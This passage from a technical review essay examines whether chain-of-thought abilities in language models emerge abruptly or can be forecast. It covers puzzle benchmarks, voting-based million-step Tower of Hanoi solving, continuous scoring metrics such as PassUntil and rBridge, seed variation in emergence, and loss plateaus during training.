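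A second criticism was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025) pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs of people when the boat holds three. Apple had tested larger groups and scored the models as failing. Its revised paper keeps only puzzles with five or fewer pairs. Most of the models had already failed with three pairs, so the correction doesn't change the overall finding for them.

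A later experiment with much smaller networks separates the length of a solution from the difficulty of its steps. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained two types of network on small versions of the same four puzzles. Their best model, with 60 million parameters, solved 81% of block-stacking puzzles that were larger than any in its training data and took about nine moves on average. No model solved any river-crossing puzzle, even at the training sizes, where solutions averaged fewer than four moves. Checking a block move requires only the top of a stack, but checking a crossing requires the positions of everyone on both banks and in the boat.

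### A million moves without an error

If the long Tower of Hanoi solutions failed because errors accumulated, giving the model a fresh start at every move should help. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without built-in reasoning, and called it separately for each move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. From each reply, a program passed only the move and the position to the next call.

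For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, then a required lead of $k$ votes picks the right one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At $p=0.999$, a single answer per move would produce about 1,050 errors over the whole puzzle. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion moves, so the chance of a flawless solution is 99.9%. The real system finished without an error.

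Once the model no longer had to read its own earlier work, its error rate per move barely changed as the researchers added disks. The strategy alone can't explain the success, because Apple's models also received an algorithm and gained nothing from it. The two experiments used different models, but the contrast strongly suggests that the long solutions failed because errors accumulated, not because any single move was too hard. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same kind of isolation in later tests on the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle to remove errors that build up through the context.

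The researchers created some of the independence in this result by discarding answers that ran too long or broke the required format. They did this because such answers often came from confused reasoning. When they kept these answers, the first two votes for a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Even in the successful run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model consistently prefers the same wrong answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

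Liu and colleagues found a similar limit for systems that check each step and retry any step that fails. In one hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and one in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. But if one in 100 accepted results were wrong and no later step corrected the error, the success rate could not exceed 37%. Allowing more retries would not raise that limit, because retrying helps only with errors that the check catches.

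The million-move solution also depended on people who already knew how to divide the puzzle into steps. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested execution and left open which important problems can't readily be divided this way. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they let the models themselves propose and vote on how to split the problem into steps, with promising results.

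## Can a chain be scored continuously, and does that predict success?

Researchers can score a chain of thought continuously in at least four ways. They can estimate the probability that a model reaches the right answer by any route, keep sampling until rare successes turn up, measure the probability that a model gives to a solution someone else wrote, or grade the steps one by one. On math word problems, some of these scores track larger models' results far better than a small model's accuracy does. But most of the forecasts that have worked for chain-of-thought tasks cover only one family of models, and some require results from the large model being forecast.

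### Every chain the model might write

The reply to Barak's argument rested on the combined probability of all the chains that end in the right answer. With $x$ for the question, $y^*$ for the right answer and $z$ for a chain of thought, it is

$$P_{\text{chain}}(y^*\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y^*\mid x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P(z\mid x)}\big[P(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from the probability of the answer without thinking. In the library example, a model might give 56 a probability of 5% straight after the question, which measures direct answering, and still reach 56 in 80% of its chains.

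Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. The right-hand side of the formula, which also appears in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025), expresses the sum as an average over chains that the model writes itself, so a researcher can estimate it by sampling some chains and averaging the results. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) uses sampled chains in the same way to train a model to raise this probability.

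This score accepts any route and any wording, including chains in which the model corrects itself. It also gives full credit to a chain that reaches the right answer by luck, as in LaMDA's penguin example, and no credit to one that goes wrong in the last line. It is in effect the expected exact-match score under random sampling.

### Sampling until an answer passes

An ordinary test can't detect very rare successes, as the rescoring of GPT-3's arithmetic showed. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed this with a method called PassUntil, in which the model keeps answering each question until $r$ answers have passed. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. In practice, they stopped after one or two successes, or gave up after a set number of attempts, such as 100,000.

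Stopping so early makes the estimate too high on average, because a lucky early success raises it sharply. If the true success rate is 1%, the average of $1/K$ is 4.7%, and waiting for a second success brings the average of $2/K$ down to 1.9%. The bias is worst for the weakest models, so it makes progress look somewhat more gradual than it is. PassUntil also suits only tasks where guessing almost never works. On a question with four options, the 25% success rate from guessing would hide any small improvement.

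A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a question with success rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. If the success rate is 0.1%, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. Researchers also use pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

### A solution that someone else wrote

Teacher forcing takes much less compute than sampling. A program feeds the model a reference solution and records the probability the model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. This needs only one pass through the text because the model doesn't generate anything.

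The catch is that a reference solution covers only one route. Suppose again that the reference for the library books subtracts first, and that the only other route adds first. Each route has just one wording, and the two models below differ in which one they prefer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of subtracting first | 90% | 5% |
| Chance of finishing correctly, on either route | 70% | 98% |
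| Probability of the reference solution | 63% | 4.9% |
| Chance of the right answer | 70% | 98% |

Model B is better at the problem but gives the reference solution about a thirteenth of the probability that model A does. Hu and colleagues rejected reference likelihood as a direct measure of success partly for this reason. The ranking depends on which tokens are scored. If the score ignored the choice of route and counted only the tokens after it, model A would get 70% and model B 98%, which is the right order.

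Averaging over tokens can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 199 of them but only 0.01 to the one number that matters. The geometric mean is still about 97% per token, so the model scores well even though it would almost always fail.

Even so, reference likelihood predicts success better than these examples suggest. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared it with the success rates of the Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) on 128 GSM8K problems and 128 competition problems from MATH. On GSM8K, it tracked the success rate more closely than training compute did. They find this puzzling, since a model can probably reach the answer in a huge number of ways. One possible reason is that all Pythia models were trained on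 essentially the same text, so they may favor much the same solution methods and wordings.

Averaging over many problems should help too. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) ranks models by how much their writing raises the likelihood of an equation's real ending, averaged over 1,363 places in mathematical texts. It does not judge single continuations. Under one of its two scoring models, GPT-5.5 scored higher with high reasoning effort than with medium effort in fewer than half of the places.

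### One step at a time

Grading each step comes closest to measuring what people mean by good reasoning, but it requires a way to check whether each step is right. A program can check the steps for box swaps or formal logic. For ordinary mathematics, researchers have paid people to label steps, which is expensive.

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, judges a step by whether chains containing it end in the right answer. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, show that such methods can flag correct steps as errors. For example, if a model can add but always fails at a later multiplication, every chain ends in a wrong answer, so the addition looks wrong too.

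Their alternative trains a second model to predict the final answer from the chain so far. The score of step $j$ is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the right answer:

$$G_j=\log p(y^*\mid z_1,\dots,z_j)-\log p(y^*\mid z_1,\dots,z_{j-1})$$

Suppose the second model gives 56 a probability of 0.1 after "4 × 18 = 72" and 0.7 after "72 − 25 = 47". The subtraction step scores 1.9. If the step is instead "72 − 25 = 57" and the probability falls to 0.05, it scores −0.7.

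This score would catch the typical first mistake that Saparov and He found, a valid step that doesn't help. But it gives no credit to a correct check of earlier work if the second model was already confident. The theory behind it assumes that after a model reaches a step it can't do, nothing it writes adds information about the answer. That assumption fits short chains better than long ones with backtracking, although Ton and colleagues argue that their score handles both.

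### Ranking models

The easiest forecast is which of several existing models will do better. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues tried this with 18 reasoning models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six benchmarks covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and programming. They collected "expert" solutions from three large open-weight models, keeping some that ended in wrong answers, and fed the last 1,000 tokens of each solution to each of the 18 models. They then computed 80 statistics, such as how often a model's top choice matched the expert's token, with extra weight on rare tokens.

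They used four benchmarks to choose or combine the statistics and then ranked the models on the other two, repeating this for all 15 splits. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one:

| Score | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge, an earlier method that weights the tokens of a reference solution | 0.33 |
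| Best single statistic on the four known benchmarks | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

So models can be ranked well without running the target benchmark. But the gap between 0.81 and 0.36 overstates the value of expert solutions, because the combination was fitted to the actual scores of 60% of the models on the four known benchmarks, while web-text loss and rBridge were not fitted to any scores. The single statistic, at 0.54, gives a fairer comparison, although selection gave it an advantage too. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a model's average score on the four known benchmarks, which might rank models quite well on the other two.

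Half of the 18 models are built on Qwen3, and one of the three experts was a Qwen3 model. Likelihood is higher when a model and an expert write in a similar style, so some of the correlation may come from the models' shared origin with that expert.

### From a small model to a larger one

A harder problem is to use a small model to estimate how a much larger one will score. This was the original purpose of rBridge, which Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, introduced for models of at most 1 billion parameters. A frontier model writes out its reasoning on each test question, and the small model reads it under teacher forcing. The loss on each token then gets a weight based on how confident the frontier model was:

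$$\text{score of a token}=-\log p_{\text{small}}(\text{token})\times w_{\text{frontier}}(\text{token})$$

In the library example, a frontier model might split its probability between subtracting first and adding first, but give "47" a probability near 1 after "72 − 25 =". The score would then depend little on the choice of route and heavily on the arithmetic, which is roughly the correction that the two-route table shows is needed.

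Koh and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion. All of them trained on the same data, and the researchers compared them after every 250 billion tokens up to 3.75 trillion. They fitted a curve from the small model's score to the large model's accuracy on four-fifths of these points and tested it on the rest. The results for the 13-billion model on two sets of math problems were as follows, with $R^2$ measuring how well the curve fitted and errors in percentage points:

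| Measured on the 1-billion model | GSM8K, $R^2$ | GSM8K, error | MATH500, $R^2$ | MATH500, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 5.2 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Token edit distance | 0.56 | 6.0 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| Likelihood of the benchmark's own reference | 0.85 | 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of the frontier model's reasoning | 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| rBridge | 0.94 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

Edit distance, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to smooth out GPT-3's arithmetic scores, gave larger prediction errors than plain accuracy on GSM8K. Nearly all of rBridge's improvement came from using the frontier model's reasoning as the reference, and the token weights added little. Across all six benchmarks, its average error was 1.4 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

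These are not forecasts in the usual sense, because fitting the curve requires training and testing the large model, and the held-out points mostly lie between points used to fit it. Both models also improve during training, so almost any smooth measure of progress would correlate with the large model's accuracy. The number of training tokens might also predict that accuracy well, but it is not among the baselines.

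A second experiment is more convincing. Koh and colleagues applied curves fitted on one dataset to another, using only a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the new data. They predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model would score 8.2% on GSM8K and 3.0% on MATH500, and it scored 8.3% and 3.6%. Their prediction for a test of common sense was almost 10 points too high. The experiment covered one new dataset and required a large model trained on the old one.

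rBridge did well here but ranked Patel's 18 models badly, most likely because Koh and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and nearly the same training. Patel's models came from several developers and had learned to reason in different styles, as is the case with models A and B.

### Extending a curve that has begun to rise

Forecasting a larger model's performance from small models alone is the most direct test of unpredictability. Hu and colleagues did this with PassUntil. They trained models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used those up to 1.5 billion to predict the results of the largest. Their best-known result is for a programming test, where they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. The only task with a chain of thought was naming a film from a row of emojis. The true success rate was 0.26%, while a curve fitted to the average success rate predicted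 0.24% and separate curves for each question predicted 0.31%.

An error of 9% or 19% is respectable for such a rare event. On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the largest model would most likely have scored zero. But the forecast extended only to a model 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and it is little help in predicting when the success rate would reach, say, 50%.

Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolated further with Pythia, still using free-form solutions to GSM8K. They fitted the success rate as a function of compute on models trained with less compute, then tested the forecast on the 12-billion-parameter model. With one attempt per question, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Reference likelihood predicted about as well, and its fitted constants stabilized on models with up to 100,000 times less compute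 than the target. On MATH, that range shrank to a factor of 100. To use reference likelihood to forecast the success of a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster must also predict that model's likelihood on the reference solutions.

Such curves hold only for one way of training. The GSM8K fit for single attempts has an "irreducible error" of about 2, which taken literally caps the success rate at $e^{-2}$, or 14%, no matter how much compute is used. But Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters scores at least 70%.

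Patel and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. For the six reasoning benchmarks, they fitted curves to the expert-solution statistics over the first 350,000 steps and extended them almost fourfold. The average error was 3% of the statistic's range during training. But they predicted the statistic rather than the share of problems solved, and they had picked whichever statistic extrapolated best on early data.

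They did predict accuracy itself over a longer stretch, from 80,000 steps to 1.4 million, but only on ten multiple-choice tests that mostly require little reasoning. Predictions from the expert-solution statistic had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute, but they were the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. They acknowledge that they have not shown that accuracy on hard reasoning tasks can be extrapolated this way.

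Good fits on selected tasks can make performance look more predictable than it is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve as pretraining loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate. The 39% is the share of tasks with a regular curve, though people often miscite it as the share of scaling laws that forecast correctly.

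The same task could also look regular in one project and irregular in another. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in a second, which used different models and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss.

Some of this irregularity may come from poorly tuned small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many training settings. They saw no scaling law for loss when they took the best of 4 settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that small errors compound in extrapolation.

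The 39% figure doesn't apply directly to chain of thought because, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, none of the 46 tasks required a model to generate an open-ended answer. But the figure does mean a forecaster can't assume a regular curve on a new task, with or without written steps.

Hu and colleagues found irregular curves with PassUntil as well. Their basic law has the form $e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. On five of eight tasks that test learning from unusual examples, success rates accelerated faster than this law allows. Compounding over several steps can't explain that. If every step follows the law at its own rate, progress depends mostly on the fast-improving steps at first and on the slowest one later, so the chain slows down relative to the law. Hu and colleagues suggest that a second internal procedure for the task overtakes the first as models grow,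 which would be a change of process. But their only evidence is that a curve with two procedures fits better, and a curve with more adjustable constants usually does.

### When a score will leave zero

PassUntil can turn a score of zero into a very small number that a forecaster can extrapolate. But on the other three of those eight tasks, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

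*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) instead uses finetuning to predict when prompted models will start to improve on a task. A model finetuned on the task succeeds at a higher pretraining loss, and therefore earlier, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and more finetuning data makes it succeed earlier still. Varying the amount of data and extrapolating back toward none gives an estimate of the loss at which prompted models will start to improve. On four tests, including GSM8K, the estimate was within 0.1 of the actual loss. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.05, the estimate could be off by up to a factor of four in compute.

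This is the most direct evidence that people can predict when performance on a chain-of-thought task will start to rise. The prediction requires training data for the task, which exists for school word problems but not for open research problems.

In September 2026, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reported forecasts of the development of induction heads, small circuits that continue a repeated pattern in a text, in individual training runs. The forecasts had a stated margin of error and followed rules fixed beforehand. They used a warning sign, a change inside the network that comes before the heads develop. The method raised no false alarms in 18 further runs in which the researchers had deliberately prevented the heads from developing. To do the same for chain of thought, researchers would first have to find such a warning sign for multi-step reasoning.

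## Do any jumps remain under continuous metrics?

Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. When researchers train the same small model many times, some runs learn a task and others don't, and a continuous metric can still show two separate groups. Within a single run, the probability of a right answer can also rise sharply during a short period of training. But chance explains part of the suddenness, and almost all of this evidence comes from short answers, multiple choice or synthetic tasks rather than free-form chains of thought.

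### A kink in the loss

In an early case, Wei and colleagues saw a bend in cross-entropy loss on three BIG-Bench tasks as LaMDA models grew. One task is transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, which spells words by their sound. In a later blog post, Wei calls the bend on this task a "large kink" that breaks the trend and is hard to predict.

The usual score for this task is BLEU, which can jump even when a model improves gradually. Loss changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, so the choice of metric can't explain the kink. But a kink is only a change in how fast the loss falls, and that is weaker evidence than a jump in the loss itself. The evidence also covers only three tasks and one model family. On another of those tasks, modified arithmetic, Wei describes the loss curve as slightly smoother.

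### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Model size is a poor predictor of when an ability appears, since longer training can make up for fewer parameters. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. At equal loss, models of different sizes got about the same scores.

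On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; GSM8K; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues describe the score above guessing on such a test as

$$s(L)=\begin{cases}f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

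where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $\eta$ is the threshold, and $f$ rises as the loss falls. Nothing in this formula requires a jump at $\eta$. A score that starts to rise gently from zero would also fit, and they report that scores climbed gradually below the threshold. Their result is therefore mainly about unpredictability, because anyone who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had a flat line to extrapolate.

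"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" tests the argument that jumps are artifacts of the metric by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. These are the probability of the correct option and a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors on all four options. Under both, models began to beat random guessing at about the same pre-training loss as under accuracy.

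The Brier score had been improving before that point, but it can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each of the four options 25% gets 0.75, a much better score. Du and colleagues therefore count only improvement below 0.75.

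Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar on three of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the loss fell on both right and wrong options, because larger models made less extreme predictions. The two losses separated only around the model size where accuracy rose. So a smoothly falling loss on the right answer doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task.

The same objection may apply to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo removed the jumps by using the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculated that only the largest model did better than guessing on those tasks, though they had to assume how the original paper had normalized its scores.

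None of this rescoring covered chain of thought. The models wrote out steps only on GSM8K and its translation, and Du and colleagues scored both by exact match alone. The flat stretch on GSM8K could therefore come from exact match being too coarse to show small improvements. A model that solves one problem in 2,000 would score zero on the test's 1,319 questions about half the time. Only the two multiple-choice exams support Du and colleagues' conclusion that continuous metrics can't remove the tipping point.

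### The same model, trained 200 times

Most scaling curves show a single training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines the run's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to find out how much the seed matters.

The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they needed a procedure that works on longer numbers than those in training. They wrote each sum from the last digit to the first, the order in which people carry, with markers to help line up the digits.

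At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the networks grew wider or deeper, the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly rose gradually, and so did the accuracy of those runs. The average over all runs was therefore fairly smooth, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

A simplified example shows how a smoothly rising chance of success can make a single scaling curve jump. Suppose that a failed run scores 2% and a successful run scores 80%, and that three developers each train one model per size:

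| Model size (smallest = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 10% | 25% | 41% | 57% | 72% |
| Developer A | 2% | 2% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Developer B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 80% |
| Developer C | 2% | 80% | 2% | 80% | 80% |

No developer sees the average, which rises in even steps. A and B would report an emergent ability at different sizes, and C would report an erratic one. With these probabilities, 57% of developers would see one clean jump and no drop.

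Zhao and colleagues trained models on another task, counting from one number to another, using 250 seeds at each model size. When they connected the runs that shared a seed number across sizes, one seed produced a sharp jump and another a nearly straight line. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws, like those of the three developers.

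Average accuracy on the counting task fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but for a while fewer runs succeeded, which explains the temporary drop in the average. Wei had cited curves that fall and then rise as a case that a different metric probably wouldn't smooth.

### Do the clusters survive a continuous metric?

Exact match could produce two clusters by itself, because small differences in accuracy per digit become large ones over 40 digits. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the worst digit of each correct answer and averaged it over the set of problems $X$:

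$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i\big[-\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\big]$$

This score changes continuously with the model's probabilities, but the runs still formed two clusters. The researchers used the worst digit because errors were rare, and averaging over all digits would have hidden them.

Some continuous metrics can create clusters too. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer vary across runs, following a single bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 4. The probability of a correct answer would then be below 10% in 29% of runs, above 90% in another 29%, and spread thinly in between for the rest. The loss on the same runs would pile up near zero and trail off without a second peak. Two peaks in loss are therefore stronger evidence of distinct groups of runs than two peaks in probability.

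The study found two peaks in loss on MMLU as well. Training large models from scratch dozens of times would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained each whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU training questions. They repeated this 80 times per mix for the smaller model. (For the larger one, the main text also gives 80, but the appendix gives 20.)

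When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0%, while another reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. The distribution of MMLU loss across runs at the 10% mix also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), but the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

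Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better at the 10% mix. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger model went through its data five times and the smaller one only twice.

The difference between the MMLU clusters also largely reflects whether a run had learned to answer multiple-choice questions, since runs near 0% failed to produce a valid option letter. Loss doesn't separate this skill from knowledge, because a model that gives all option letters a low probability gives the right one a low probability too. Still, the format can't explain every threshold on MMLU. Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, and they suspect that MMLU's threshold comes from its harder questions.

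### Two rules and a minimum size

In an experiment that bears on the change of process, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fit both rules, so only a special test could show which rule a network had learned.

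With three layers, the networks scored around 70% on that test, and few applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs followed the correct rule every time, while some always followed the wrong one. Chance influenced which rule each six-layer network learned. The clusters remained here too when performance was measured by loss.

The addition experiment also contains an abrupt change with size. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which can focus on different earlier tokens. Networks with eight heads per layer all failed on 40-digit sums if they had fewer than three layers. At three layers, a cluster of highly successful runs appeared, without an intermediate stage in which all the runs were slightly better. With six layers, the successful cluster appeared at two heads per layer.

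Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The result is the study's best evidence for a true threshold in size. However, going from one head to two roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the change may be less sharp than it looks, and successes could appear gradually within that range.

The study concludes that both camps are partly wrong. Supporters of emergence are right that a network can be too small for a task, but a published curve may jump only at a much larger size, because most runs just above the minimum size still fail. Skeptics are right that something can improve smoothly even when the curve jumps. Here, however, the chance that a run succeeds is what improves smoothly, and the difference between successful and failed runs remains under a continuous metric. A forecaster would need to estimate both that chance and how well a successful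 run performs.

### Jumps during a single training run

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model trains, in pretraining or in later reinforcement learning. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies this in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The model receives 16 numbers and has to copy the first, then add each neighboring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. For example, given 3, 5, 14, it should produce 3, 8, 2.

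The loss stayed nearly flat for a long stretch and then dropped suddenly to its best value. Loss is a continuous metric, and the network saw new examples at every step, so neither harsh scoring nor delayed generalization from memorized examples can explain the drop. During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number, but it tended to repeat the same number in the rest of its output.

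A measure of the network's attention showed gradual progress underneath. To produce the second output, for example, the network needs only the first and second inputs. Gopalani and Hu calculated the share of attention that went to the inputs needed for each output:

$$\text{attention progress}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from output $i$ to position $j$, and $\Omega$ contains the pairs that matter. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely moved.

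Interventions suggest that this hidden progress helps cause the later drop. Strengthening attention to the right inputs made the network learn faster, and weakening it prolonged the plateau. A network that started with the correct attention pattern had no significant plateau, but starting with the other main components already trained made little difference.

The jump in loss is real, but the computation behind it develops gradually. As in Barak's parity experiment, though, computing the smooth measure requires already knowing which inputs matter.

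Similar jumps occur in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. In one test, the input is a sequence that starts with 1 and ends with 9, followed by the same sequence without the final 9. The probability the model assigned to 9 as the next token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

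The timing varied between runs, and some smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the rise into the one just before it, and this alone recovered most of the improvement.

Here the attention patterns themselves seemed to change abruptly, from nearly uniform to clearly structured. But most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a gradual change between two checkpoints could have looked abrupt. The researchers also tested single prompts, partly because the timing differed slightly between prompts for the same task. Averaging over many prompts would make the rise less steep. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were elementary and that it is still unknown whether larger models acquire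 more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

A sudden change during training can still be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates before these pattern-copying circuits appear:

$$U=e^{\alpha}B^{\beta}C^{\gamma}$$

$B$ is the batch size, $C$ is the length of text the model sees at once, and the other three constants come from a fit. According to the fit, doubling $C$ cuts the number of updates by about a third. The formula fitted well across six combinations of $B$ and $C$ ($R^2=0.97$), and the standard deviation across three seeds was about 2% to 16% of the number of updates. This pattern is much more regular than the one in the Pythia tests, though it comes from few seeds.

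Many abrupt changes can also add up to a smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues favor an earlier theory in which a model learns many small skills suddenly, at different times, so its overall loss falls steadily. Multi-step reasoning might work the same way. If arithmetic, reading the question and keeping track of the goal each appear suddenly but at different times, scores on a mixed set of word problems could rise gradually.

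### Has anyone repeated this with free-form chains?

No published study seems to have trained many seeds at several model sizes and scored their free-form chains of thought. The 40-digit additions are closest in structure to a chain of thought, because an early carrying mistake can make a later digit wrong. But each sum has only one correct answer, and the networks couldn't vary their method or wording as a model can when it explains a word problem.

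The closest experiment with free-form reasoning is *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which finetuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed varied by 7.7 percentage points in accuracy, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, so the seed affected the answer format, as it did on MMLU, but the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

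Three finetuning runs of one model can't show whether results fall into clusters or how their distribution changes with size. The paper estimates that confirming even its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

Chance in pretraining also affects scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight random seeds. Benchmark scores varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights differed, although scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, were fairly stable. The 2022 PaLM results come from one model at each size, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference between the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters would appear again in another pair of runs.

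Anyone looking for clusters in chains of thought will also have to separate random variation in training from random variation in sampling. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine already trained reasoning models 20 times each on mathematics problems. Each model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points between tests, and the variation was especially large on a competition with only 30 questions. Comparing success rates between training seeds would therefore require many sampled chains per question from each trained model.

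## Does writing out steps change what a model can compute?

Writing out steps does, in principle, change what a transformer can compute. When it answers directly, it can carry out only a fixed number of operations one after another, however long the question is. Each token it writes lets it run again, using the intermediate results already in the text. Theorists have proved that this lets a transformer solve problems it probably can't solve when answering directly, though that limit depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

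### One pass through the network

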